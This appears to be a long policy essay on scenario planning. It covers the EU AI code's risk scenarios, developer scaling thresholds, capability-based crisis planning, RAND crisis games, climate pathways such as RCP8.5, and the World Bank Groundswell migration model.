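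Signatories must consider at least four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They promise to write "appropriate" risk scenarios for each, but the code sets no minimum number or level of detail. They then model how the harm could happen and estimate its probability and severity. Estimates can be ranges, in percentages or euros, or words such as "moderate".

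Evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers in the relevant scenario would be. A developer can skip some requirements for a new model that is as safe as an older one. One condition is that the developer foresees no materially different risk scenario for the new model. This gives developers a reason to write few and vague scenarios, which make it easier to foresee nothing new. The AI Office would have to read the scenarios closely to notice this.

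The code's list of risk sources covers some conditions outside the model itself, including how a developer releases it, how many people use it, how closely people supervise it, and the balance between attack and defence. A recital adds that developers should extrapolate current adoption rates. But these provisions don't require developers to test their risk scenarios against several possible futures. A developer could assess the hospital attack using only current trends, without considering what happens if open-weight models catch up.

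The code's security commitments, which are meant to prevent theft and leaks, don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. This exemption is reasonable, since a thief would gain little, but how many models it covers depends on the scenario. It would cover few advanced models in Transformation Economy, where two companies lead the field, while in Open Frontier it could cover all except the very best. A developer deciding how much to invest in security therefore has to judge how strong open-weight competition will be.

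### Estimating when models will reach a risk tier

The code uses forecasting most clearly in its rules on risk tiers. For each of the four risks, a developer defines measurable tiers of danger, based mainly on what its models can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The developer then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it must state its assumptions and uncertainties. A sample safety framework from METR (2025), which draws mainly on the code, has a section for these estimates.

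How soon a model reaches a safety tier depends heavily on the assumed pace of progress. Suppose a developer sets its next cyberattack tier at a time horizon of 160 hours. Reaching it from METR's 27 hours in November 2026 would take log₂(160 ÷ 27) = 2.6 doublings. That is about 9 months if time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, but 18 months at the older pace of one doubling every seven months.

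Signatories review their frameworks at least once every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework no longer works. At the faster pace, the developer in this example could pass the tier before its next annual review. Giving a separate estimated date for each pace would show this problem in advance, and the code allows developers to do this.

Outsiders will have trouble checking the estimates. Developers give the AI Office their full frameworks but only have to publish summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office could compare the companies' dates with one another and with what later happened. In July 2025, however, the independent experts who led the drafting of the chapter warned that nobody at the office had the job of following the frontier of AI development. Their statement, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security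 Chapter*, recommends a foresight unit staffed by people with technical experience.

### How developers plan for faster or slower progress

In March 2023, Anthropic published an early set of scenarios for its own planning. The three scenarios differed in how hard advanced AI would be to make safe. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques would largely suffice, and the company could concentrate on misuse and the social effects of automation. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe was possible, but a major research effort could prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody could make such systems safe, and Anthropic's role would be to collect the evidence and warn the world. The company added that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed.

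These cases leave out speed, although speed matters most in the intermediate one, where researchers can solve the problem only if they have enough time. They also include no observable signal for when the company should switch plans.

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied safeguards to its models' capabilities, however quickly those developed. The first version committed Anthropic to pausing if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. According to Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, version 3, from February 2026, makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by rivals. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors and a chapter of recommendations for the whole industry.

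The policy therefore depends on how far ahead the leading developer is, which CFG also used as a driver. It would not require a company to slow down if close rivals refused to act, even though competition might make that scenario the more dangerous one.

Version 3 also has a threshold for the rate of progress, which applies when AI could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1 because readers could interpret "doubling" in more than one way. METR estimates that development at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. If METR's baseline is comparable with the 2018–2024 rate, the company is close to the threshold or has already passed it.

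Crossing it has modest consequences. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would then pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned work on security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company says missing these goals would reflect poorly on it, but it doesn't treat them as hard commitments.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 committed the company to halt further development if AI self-improvement reached the framework's highest level, until it had specified adequate safeguards. One sign of that level was a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. This measure gives a late warning because it needs several months of data. After three months at that speed, AI would already have made as much progress as 15 months would bring at the 2024 rate.

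Both companies planned for rapid progress by setting a threshold rather than writing separate plans for slow and fast progress. A threshold is easier to apply, but the rest of the policy can still depend on an assumed pace. For example, Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months. If time horizons double every seven months, they grow by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 between reports. If they double every 3.6 months, the factor is 1.8 to 3.2. A report due after each doubling would work at either pace.

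### From crises to what a government must be able to do

A developer's threshold specifies what the developer will do, but a government also needs to know who should respond if a dangerous model escapes the company's control, and what legal powers they would need. Mengesha and colleagues approach this through *capability-based planning*, which starts from the capabilities a government would need across many different crises, such as being able to stop the deployment of a model.

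Planning with a set of scenarios differs from ranking threats by likelihood and preparing for the highest-ranked. An influenza pandemic topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid-19. A poorly chosen set of scenarios can also distort planning. Twelve of the 15 American national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities drawn from them.

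To avoid such a bias, Mengesha and colleagues chose the dimensions of their scenarios in advance. They used four classes of threat (loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks) and three yes/no questions for each. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether someone intends the harm, whether only a few actors have the AI, and whether a person approves the decisive action. Three questions give eight combinations per class, or 32 in all. They collected scenarios from published work and chose the most severe one when several fitted the same combination. The paper gives the total number of scenarios as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

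They then compared capabilities with scenarios one pair at a time, first asking three yes/no questions: does the scenario create a need for the capability, could a competent government improvise it in time, and would the response fail without it? They also rated the capability's effectiveness and its harmful side effects from 1 to 3. A planner can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. Under the "no-regret" rule, which is looser than the strict meaning of the term, a capability scores a point for each scenario that needs it, provided that its effectiveness is at least 2 and its side effects are no worse than 2.

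The results are preliminary. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself instead of using an expert panel. With 28 scenarios, the ratings cover 364 of 1,820 capability-scenario pairs, or a fifth.

Most decision rules produced nearly the same ranking, with mobilising institutions and joint international action near the top. If a larger study confirms this, a government could start on those two before deciding how cautious it wants to be. The exception is the rule that counts only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilisation scores 0.04, or about one scenario in 28, while containing a model's deployment scores 0.32, or nine in 28. Coordination therefore seems to help in many crises but rarely change their course.

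### Variation within a class of threat

Mengesha and colleagues also counted how many capabilities were indispensable in each scenario. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were, so one missing capability could make the response fail. Biological scenarios had few indispensable capabilities. But the counts varied about as much within a threat class as between classes.

In an invented example, four loss-of-control scenarios need 12, 12, 6 and 6 capabilities, and four biological scenarios need 6, 6, 0 and 0. The averages are 9 and 3. The variance within each class is 9, and so is the variance between the two averages. A planner who knows only a scenario's class and prepares for the class average will be wrong by three capabilities every time.

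Mengesha and colleagues conclude that planners should pay more attention to a scenario's dimensions than to its type of threat. Their data don't yet establish this. They chose scenarios that differed as much as possible within each class, so some of the variation comes from their selection, and inconsistent ratings would add to it. To support their conclusion, they would need to show that the counts rise and fall with particular dimensions. In the invented example, this would be true if the four scenarios with the higher counts were all ones in which only a few actors had the AI.

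The paper also connects its risk scenarios to the British world scenarios. A first rough assessment found that each risk scenario could occur in at least two of the five worlds, but that few could occur in Slow Burn. A government that uses the library therefore prepares mainly for worlds with very capable AI. Because each risk scenario counts equally, this emphasis affects the ranking of capabilities, much as the number of scenarios affects an equally weighted forecast.

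The cheapest recommendations depend least on these details. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to decide now which institution would lead in each class of crisis, and to check their contacts with AI companies and allied regulators. Governments would also have to find out which capabilities they already have and decide when to pay for the rest, because the method doesn't cover either step.

### RAND's crisis games

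In each of RAND's "Infinite Potential" games, players face a crisis in which advances in artificial general intelligence outpace governance, and they work out immediate and longer-term responses. The sessions for *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* lasted two hours and usually had 10 to 16 players. The players came from the United States, Europe and Asia. Some had worked in government or led companies or civil-society groups, and others studied AI policy or worked at think tanks. Note-takers filled in a standard template, an internal AI tool combined the notes, and researchers reviewed the result.

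| RAND report | Games | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Crisis, and Business and Civil Society | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 |
| Five scenarios: Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, Business and Civil Society, and two about energy, one set in Europe and one in Korea | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 |
| Games in Europe or with European scenarios | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Published October 2025 |

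These numbers can't be added together because the same game may appear in more than one report. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI puts the total number of simulations in the hundreds. RAND uses its games to find gaps in governments' preparations. The AI Futures Project also used tabletop exercises, mainly to help write AI 2027.

In the economic and social games, players warned that AI could eliminate whole categories of jobs faster than retraining programmes and unemployment systems could respond, and that income tax revenue would shrink just as demand for public spending rose. They also worried that a few AI companies might become powerful enough to resist oversight. They found no good answer to competition with China, since adopting AI rapidly could worsen unrest at home, but the United States could lose its economic and geopolitical position if it adopted AI slowly.

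RAND recommends monitoring the labour market in real time and authorising emergency spending in advance, so that it can start when job losses cross a threshold. It also recommends that governments be able to evaluate advanced AI themselves instead of relying on what companies report, and that they have playbooks for dealing with dominant AI companies. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) draw on games about a biological threat to propose better biological surveillance, early warning and intelligence.

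Players' recommendations also varied with how much time they believed the government had, according to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). That belief depended on how they defined artificial general intelligence (AGI), so players around the same table were in effect responding to different scenarios. Those who expected the first country to build AGI to gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures.

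### What the games can establish

Games are a good way to discover problems that are hard to see in a written plan. If former officials can't agree on who has the authority to shut down a data centre, the real government may have the same problem, and lawyers can check whether it does. Girven, one of the RAND researchers behind the games, describes preparedness as a discipline that people must practise in advance. Players may benefit from that practice even if their predictions are wrong.

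Player feedback is much weaker evidence about the world outside the game. The players started from the premise that AI could outpace government, so it is unsurprising that they found existing tools too slow. Their warnings about sudden job losses also describe a more extreme future than most economists expect. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist expected labour force participation to fall by only three or four percentage points by 2030, even if AI progress was rapid. Preparing for something worse may still be sensible, but the games can't show how likely it is.

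Agreement across the 26 games is weaker evidence than 26 independent results would be, because players received similar briefings and many came from the same policy circles. They also faced no voters, markets or courts, so a proposal that all of them supported might still fail in practice. A two-hour game can't show whether a basic income would keep people out of poverty or whether Congress would pay for it.

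RAND could learn more by running some of the games as experiments. It could give a playbook to a randomly chosen half of the groups and measure how long each group takes to name a lead agency and find the legal authority it needs. All the groups would need the same information about the speed of AI progress, or differences of the kind seen in Two Moonshots could obscure the playbook's effect. With 26 games, 13 with the playbook and 13 without, RAND could detect a large improvement but probably not a small one.

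## How climate assessment uses scenarios

RAND's players gave advice that was hard to compare because they imagined different speeds of AI progress. Climate researchers have the same problem on a much larger scale. They can't combine a study of Indian wheat with a study of Dutch flood insurance unless both assume the same warming and, ideally, the same growth in population and wealth. They have therefore built four shared sets of scenarios since 2000. One pathway from the second set, RCP8.5, led to a long dispute about what a high-end scenario is for.

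### From population to temperature

Researchers first write a storyline about society and turn it into figures for population and economic growth. Integrated assessment models, such as GATE, then calculate how much energy and land that society would use and what it would emit. Earth system models, which simulate the atmosphere, oceans, ice and carbon cycle, estimate how much warming those emissions would cause. Finally, other researchers combine the warming with the original population and economic figures to estimate the harm to crops, cities or health.

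The step from society to emissions rests on an identity named after the Japanese economist Yoichi Kaya:

CO₂ = population × (GDP ÷ population) × (energy ÷ GDP) × (CO₂ ÷ energy)

Rounded present-day values are 8 billion people, $12,500 of income per person, 6 megajoules of energy per dollar and 60 grams of CO₂ per megajoule. Multiplied together, they give emissions of 36 billion tonnes (Gt) of CO₂ a year. Over the next 75 years, income per person would triple if it rose by 1.5% a year, and energy use per dollar would roughly halve if it fell by 1% a year. If the population also grew to 9.9 billion, the world would use about 1,070 exajoules (EJ) of energy a year instead of 600, and emissions would depend on which fuels supplied that energy.

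| CO₂ per unit of energy | Grams per megajoule in 2100 | Emissions in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises as the world returns to coal | 90 | 96 Gt |
| Stays the same | 60 | 64 Gt |
| Falls by 1% a year | 28 | 30 Gt |
| Falls by 2% a year | 13 | 14 Gt |

Population and income per person are the same in every row, yet the highest figure is nearly seven times the lowest. Like the identity for the number of AI systems, this one holds by definition, so it can't show whether a richer world would burn more coal or replace its power stations sooner. Modellers need a fuller model to choose values that are consistent with each other.

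The temperature in 2100 depends mainly on the total CO₂ emitted by then. The location of the emissions hardly matters, because CO₂ mixes through the whole atmosphere.

### From storylines to a matrix

The 40 emissions scenarios that the IPCC published in 2000 were part of a sequence that ran from storylines to emissions to warming. They assumed no climate policy, so they could not show what such a policy would achieve.

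Work on a replacement began in 2007. According to RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), the modellers had no time to start from scratch, so they first chose four *representative concentration pathways* (RCPs) that spanned the published literature and left the matching social storylines for later. This let climate modellers begin at once. Each RCP's number gives its *radiative forcing* in 2100, the change in the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre. The four levels were 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5, compared with about 2.3 in 2011. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017) point out in *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?* that many different societies could produce any one of these pathways.

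The storylines followed in 2017 as five *shared socioeconomic pathways* (SSPs): sustainability (SSP1), middle of the road (SSP2), regional rivalry (SSP3), inequality (SSP4) and fossil-fuelled development (SSP5). Researchers arranged them in a matrix, with the five societies as rows and levels of forcing as columns. A modeller starts with a society that has no climate policy, then adds policies, such as a price on carbon, until its emissions are low enough for the chosen column. SSP1-2.6, for example, is the sustainable society with enough climate policy to keep forcing at 2.6. Some combinations are hard to reach. Only SSP5, in which each person uses 3.3 times as much energy in 2100 as in 2016, had emissions high enough for the 8.5 column.

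The matrix lets researchers change one thing at a time. The figures below are invented and show yearly deaths from heat in one region.

| Society | Forcing of 4.5 | Forcing of 7.0 |
|---|---|---|
| SSP1 (sustainability) | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| SSP3 (regional rivalry) | 40,000 | 90,000 |

Extra warming causes 10,000 more deaths in SSP1 but 50,000 more in SSP3, where fewer people can afford cooling or good hospitals. A team that compared only the top left cell with the bottom right would find a difference of 80,000 deaths and couldn't tell how much of it came from the climate. Four teams could also fill one cell each. If two teams fill the same cell and disagree, the difference must come from their models, because they share assumptions about society and warming.

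Defining societies separately from levels of forcing also saves a great deal of computing. With five societies and four levels of forcing, climate modellers can run four simulations instead of 20, and other researchers can pair each result with any society that could plausibly produce that level of forcing. Migration researchers, among others, have built on the SSPs.

### How a high-end case became "business as usual"

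*RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao et al., 2011) describes a world with a large population, slow income growth, modest technical progress and no climate policy. Coal investment keeps getting cheaper in this world, while the costs of solar, wind and nuclear power stop falling. Its successor, SSP5-8.5, reaches the same forcing with a much smaller and richer population.

The original pathway was at roughly the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy, according to *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026). It was more plausible in 2011 than it looks now, because global emissions had grown by 30% in a decade and coal use by nearly 50%.

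Many users misleadingly called RCP8.5 "business as usual", partly because it was the only one of the four RCPs without climate policy, and so the only one researchers could use as a comparison when measuring the benefit of a policy. Modellers called such a scenario a baseline or reference case. "Business as usual" can mean a world without new policy, but also one in which present trends continue. *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, a paper on coral reef experiments, used the phrase in the first sense. A South Korean policy study, *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, described RCP8.5 as what would happen if current emissions continued.

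An extreme baseline makes any policy look more effective. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026), warming by 2100 reaches 4.7 °C under SSP5-8.5 and 2.9 °C if 2025 policies continue. A programme that held warming to 1.8 °C would appear to prevent 2.9 °C of warming relative to the first baseline but only 1.1 °C relative to the second.

### The case against RCP8.5, and for it

Ritchie and Dowlatabadi traced the pathway's emissions to an assumption about coal. Coal use per person had been roughly steady since the 1920s, but it grew for an extended period in 98% of the no-policy scenarios in the database for the IPCC's 2014 report. In the median scenario, coal production rose from 150 EJ in 2016 to 500 EJ in 2100.

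This relied on a theory, published by Rogner in 1997, that extraction gets cheaper with practice. At a gain of 1% a year, fuel that costs $40 to extract now would cost 40 × 0.99⁵⁰ = $24 after 50 years. Rogner's supply curves applied all such future gains immediately, so a model could treat coal that nobody yet knew how to mine economically as already cheap. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi found no empirical test of the learning rate that modellers used. All the models behind the main RCP and SSP scenarios used curves of this kind, so their agreement about coal was not evidence that coal use would grow.

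Ritchie and Dowlatabadi concluded that RCP8.5 was "exceptionally unlikely" and should not be a research priority. They also examined an estimate that gave it a 12% probability by weighting coal assessments published between 1913 and 2008 equally, and argued that dropping the outdated assessments would reduce the probability to virtually zero. But correcting the coal figures does not make RCP8.5 a moderate scenario. BloombergQuint's *Misleading Coal Estimates May Have Skewed Climate Projections* (2017) reports their finding that its emissions would fall by 15% if gas replaced the excess coal, or by 30% if clean energy did.

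In *Emissions*, published in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. The climatologist Michael Mann objected in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020). Gavin Schmidt of NASA was happy to drop the "business as usual" label but wrote in *BAU wow wow* (2020) that doing so was "not very substantive".

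Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended the pathway itself. They argued in 2020 that it matched cumulative emissions, and later that year they called it neither problematic nor misleading in their *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*. Matching cumulative emissions is a weak test, because pathways that differ widely by 2100 have barely separated after 15 years. Annual emissions have also been closer to RCP4.5 over the past decade.

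A better defence is that some dangers appear only at high levels of warming, and researchers need a scenario that reaches those levels to study them, whether or not the pathway is likely. Warming could also release more carbon from soils and oceans than expected, so that lower emissions produced a higher forcing. In a 2022 report quoted by the University of Hamburg blog Climate Matters, the IPCC called high-end scenarios useful for exploring risks but said that authors should not present them as business as usual.

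*How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021) called the misuse of scenarios "one of the most significant failures of scientific integrity in the twenty-first century". The criticism is fair for studies that used RCP8.5 as a forecast or as the only baseline. But a study of what would happen to coral if forcing reached 8.5 watts per square metre is a projection, and it remains valid however unlikely that level of forcing becomes.

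### The high end in the 2026 scenarios

The newest set of scenarios comes from ScenarioMIP, the group that designs them for the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which dozens of modelling centres run the same experiments. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) published the design in April in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, and the emissions data became public in September. Hausfather estimated the warming with a simple climate model, so results from Earth system models may differ.

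| Scenario | Society | Main assumption | CO₂ emitted, 2024–2100 | Warming in 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | SSP3 | Governments roll back climate policy | 3,820 Gt | 3.3 °C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | SSP5 | As High until mid-century, then deep cuts | 2,566 Gt | 2.8 °C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | SSP2 | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 Gt | 2.9 °C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | SSP2 | Stronger policy comes late | 1,757 Gt | 2.3 °C (1.7–3.3) |
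| Low | SSP2 | Warming likely stays below 2 °C | 673 Gt | 1.8 °C (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-Negative | SSP2 | Warming passes 1.5 °C, then large-scale carbon removal | 384 Gt | 1.7 °C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | SSP1 | Warming passes 1.5 °C by as little as possible | 310 Gt | 1.6 °C (1.1–2.5) |

None of the seven scenarios assumes a world without climate policy. Van Vuuren and colleagues judge that climate policy, cheaper renewable energy and recent emission trends have made SSP5-8.5 implausible. They designed the High scenario to be "as high as plausible", assuming that cooperation fails, interest in fossil fuels revives and renewable energy costs stop falling. They state that High is neither business as usual nor a reference case for the other scenarios, and that Medium is not the most likely outcome.

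Scenario developers don't assign probabilities to their scenarios, because doing so would require judgements that many of their colleagues don't share. Other researchers have estimated these probabilities. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* estimates that the chance of emissions in 2100 exceeding those of SSP5-8.5 is well below 1%.

The highest scenarios of the three earlier generations all reached 4.6 to 4.9 °C in Hausfather's calculations, so the drop to 3.3 °C is large. People disagree about its cause. Chris Smith, who helped design the new set, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was plausible in 2010 and that the world has since made it implausible by slowing the growth of emissions. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead* (2026), denies that cheap renewables or climate policy made it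 implausible. Hausfather's estimate lies between these views. He attributes about 0.7 °C of the roughly 1.7 °C gap between SSP5-8.5 and current policies to real progress, and the rest to a baseline that was never very likely.

Pielke also calls the old high-end scenarios "impossible futures", which goes too far. Van Vuuren and colleagues define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, so an implausible one can still happen. Extreme warming also remains possible under a lower emissions scenario. According to the World Climate Research Programme's *cmip7 scenarios explainer*, warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100 if the climate proves more sensitive than expected. Hausfather puts the chance of exceeding 4 °C by 2150 under the High scenario at around 60%.

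President Trump soon used the revision politically, claiming in May 2026 that the UN's top climate committee had admitted that its RCP8.5 projections were wrong. The IPCC had not admitted this, and it neither developed nor owned the pathway. But researchers had called this conditional projection "business as usual" for years, which made it easier to present its replacement as evidence of a failed forecast. AI scenario teams revise their work far more often, so they will face this problem sooner.

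### What depends on physics

Once the social assumptions are set, climate projections use a tested physical model. Reason's *Worst-Case 'Climate Porn' Is Counterproductive to Addressing Real Climate Change* describes a study that fed actual emissions into early climate models and found that the models had projected three decades of temperatures fairly well. This is the test proposed earlier for the insurance projection, where an analyst enters the drivers' actual values. AI researchers could run the same test, but they have no established laws connecting a model's abilities to job losses or cyberattacks. Even with good physics, the range of projected temperatures is wide. The High scenario has a range of 1.8 °C from a single emissions path, more than four times the difference between the central estimates for High and Medium.

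Climate researchers also have a common physical measure of outcome. The High scenario has 3,510 Gt more cumulative CO₂ emissions and 1.7 °C more warming than Very Low, or about 0.48 °C per 1,000 Gt. A straight line through those two scenarios predicts the warming in the other five to within about 0.1 °C. Cumulative CO₂ therefore captures most of the information about society that a climate model requires, so researchers can pair one climate simulation with several societies.

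No comparable number exists for AI. In the invented hospital example, two worlds with the same capability score had very different numbers of successful attacks because of who could use the models and how well hospitals defended themselves. Perplexity, time horizons and training compute capture little of this. An AI study would have to report several measures, and its results for one society might not apply to another.

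Climate scenarios also leave out the effect of climate change on the economy. Van Vuuren and colleagues omit it deliberately, because impact researchers add the damage later and would otherwise count it twice. They concede that the omission matters most in the High scenario, where the damage would be greatest. AI scenarios can't leave feedback until a later stage, because developers already use AI to help build its successors, and a serious incident could change regulation within months.

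### What AI researchers could copy

A matrix would be useful for AI even without one measure of outcome. Placing the five British scenarios in a grid by their capability and adoption scores shows which combinations are missing.

| Capability | Adoption 1–2 | Adoption 3 | Adoption 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | None |
| 3–4 | None | None | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
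| 5 | None | None | Take-Off |

Five of the nine cells are empty, including both cells for capable but little-used AI. There may be good reasons to leave some empty, but the developers would have to explain them. Officials could then add the same policy to each occupied cell, as climate modellers add a carbon price to each SSP, and see where it helps.

The use of shared data would be easier to copy, since it needs no theory of how AI affects society. *The representative concentration pathways* (van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues, 2011) describes how researchers adjusted the output of different models for the RCPs to match historical observations while keeping each scenario's own trend. For CMIP7, teams matched the emissions in their scenarios to the observed figures for 2023. AI projections have no agreed starting values. METR's change of tasks raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon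 by more than half, so two teams using the same growth rate but different estimates could differ by that much throughout their projections. A public file with one value for each model and task set would prevent this and misreadings like the one in the OECD paper.

Climate modellers also run the same scenario through several integrated assessment models, publish the resulting versions in a database and choose one as the "marker" for the computationally demanding climate simulations. AI researchers could do the same with GATE and rival economic models. The coal episode is a reason to interpret the results cautiously, though. If all the models take their growth rate from METR's data, their agreement will be little evidence that the rate is right.

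The climate timetable is much too slow for AI. A new round comes every six or seven years, and planning for the latest one began in June 2023. In the previous round, the years from 2015 to 2020 were still in the future when the first emissions projections were made, but had passed by the time the last climate simulations were run. This did limited harm because the projections ran to 2100, but a similar delay would outlast most AI scenarios, which end around 2030. On the British figures, the time horizon for software tasks grew 180-fold in less than two years.

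AI researchers should also be slower to discard their high-end cases. Climate researchers lowered theirs after emissions had grown more slowly than in RCP8.5 for more than a decade. For AI, by contrast, METR's latest measurement is above the OECD's fastest curve, although changes to the tasks may explain much of the difference.

Published proposals cover parts of such a system. *Exploring the Societal and Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a method for generating AI scenarios, but two teams using it could still choose drivers that can't be compared. Mengesha's registry would give companies and agencies one library of scenarios to plan against, and the British government already wants its departments to share a baseline. Climate researchers share numerical inputs as well as narratives. An AI version could begin with three capability paths, three levels of adoption and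 one file of starting values, revised every six months. Researchers would have to name the version they used, since a result based on the spring figures might be out of date by autumn.

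## How migration assessment uses scenarios

Migration researchers have to predict what people will decide to do under policies that governments keep changing, whereas climate modellers can reduce most of what they need to know about a society to its total emissions and calculate the rest from physics. If a ministry projects 500,000 arrivals under current rules, tightens its visa policy in response and then receives 300,000, nobody can tell whether the projection was wrong, because the rules it assumed were no longer in force.

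The evidence is also weaker. In *Reducing uncertainty in Delphi surveys*, Sohst, Acostamadiedo and Tjaden (2023) point out that migration data are often missing, poor or not comparable between countries, and that experts share no general theory of migration. Sudden events can also outweigh any trend. Asylum applications in the EU peaked in 2015 and 2016, and in 2022 Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine sent millions more people into the EU.

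Governments still want numerical estimates of future migration to plan housing, schools and border staffing. Researchers have tried to produce these estimates by modelling where people will live and by asking experts.

### How the Groundswell model works

The best-known modelling comes from two World Bank reports. *Groundswell* (Kumari Rigaud, de Sherbinin and colleagues, 2018) projected climate migration within the countries of Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Latin America up to 2050. *Groundswell Part II* (Clement, Kumari Rigaud and colleagues, 2021) added North Africa, East Asia and the Pacific, and Eastern Europe and Central Asia, for a total of 106 countries. By 2026 the first report had more than 150,000 downloads and 1,300 citations, according to *The World Bank's Groundswell Report Series* by CIESIN, the Columbia University centre that helped build the model.

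Both reports use a *gravity model*, which assumes that large populations attract people and that the attraction fades with distance. The modellers divide each country into cells about 14 kilometres across and calculate how attractive each cell i is:

vᵢ = Aᵢ × lᵢ × Σ Pⱼ^α × e^(−β × dᵢⱼ)

Here Pⱼ is the population of cell j and dᵢⱼ is its distance from cell i. The parameter α sets how strongly large populations attract people, and β sets how quickly the attraction fades with distance. The term lᵢ excludes land where people can't settle, such as protected areas and coasts that the sea is likely to flood. Aᵢ adjusts for local conditions, including water and crops.

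The calculation has four steps:

1. Water and crop models estimate river flow and harvests in each decade, and the modellers express these as deviations from the 1970–2010 average. A value of −0.6 means 60% below average.
2. The modellers fit α and β to population changes between 1990 and 2010. They then estimate how much of the remaining error goes together with changes in water and crops.
3. For each decade to 2050, the model shares out a country's projected urban and rural population growth among the cells in proportion to their attractiveness.
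4. The modellers repeat the run without climate effects and subtract it from the first. They add up the differences in all cells that have more people in the run with climate effects, and call the total "climate migrants".

To illustrate what this total means, suppose a country's urban population will grow by 100,000 in a decade, and its three cities have attractiveness scores of 5, 3 and 2. A water shortage then lowers the first city's score to 4.

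| City | Growth without climate effects | Growth with climate effects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 44,444 | −5,556 |
| B | 30,000 | 33,333 | +3,333 |
| C | 20,000 | 22,222 | +2,222 |

The model would estimate 5,556 climate migrants. But City A still grows, so it is possible that none of its residents left. The "migrants" may be villagers who would otherwise have moved to A but chose B.

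Clement and colleagues acknowledge that gravity models don't represent migration directly. They argue that migration redistributes people much faster than births and deaths do, so a difference between the two runs should mostly reflect people moving. That is reasonable, but the method gives only a net figure, so a family moving from A to B cancels out another moving from B to A.

### The range behind 216 million

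The three Groundswell scenarios combine two of the SSPs, the climate researchers' storylines about society, with two emissions pathways.

| Scenario | Development | Emissions | Climate migrants by 2050: average | Reported range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Unequal (SSP4) | High (RCP8.5) | 170.3 million | 124.6–216.1 million |
| More inclusive development | Moderate (SSP2) | High (RCP8.5) | 125.2 million | 90.9–159.7 million |
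| More climate-friendly | Unequal (SSP4) | Low (RCP2.6) | 78.4 million | 44.2–112.6 million |

The headline figure of 216 million migrants is the top of the range for the pessimistic scenario and equals almost 3% of the projected population of the six regions. The scenarios do not include the fourth combination, moderate development with low emissions, although the World Bank recommends it.

Each average comes from four runs, which use different climate, water and crop models. Although the report labels the ends of each range "minimum" and "maximum", they lie equally far from the average in every region. They are therefore almost certainly the ends of the 95% confidence interval that the appendix defines as

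average ± 1.96 × standard deviation ÷ √4.

This interval extends about one standard deviation on each side, so a single run can fall outside it. It measures how precisely the four runs determine their average, and the uncertainty about migration in 2050 is much wider. The World Bank's *Climate Change Could Force Over 140 Million to Migrate Within Countries* (2018) called the equivalent figure a "worst-case scenario", but the model itself included worse cases.

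In another respect the range is too wide. The 216.1 million figure is the sum of the upper limits for the six regions, which assumes all six turn out high together. If the regional errors were independent, the range for the total would be about 149 to 192 million. The projections for all six regions use the same climate models, so their errors are probably correlated, though not perfectly.

The World Bank also says that action could cut climate migration by "up to 80 percent". That figure compares the top of the pessimistic scenario's range with the bottom of the climate-friendly scenario's range. The climate-friendly average is 54% lower than the pessimistic one. In his foreword, the bank's Juergen Voegele attributes the 80% cut to lower emissions, development and help with adaptation combined, but the climate-friendly scenario changes only emissions.

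### Criticisms of Groundswell, and the replies

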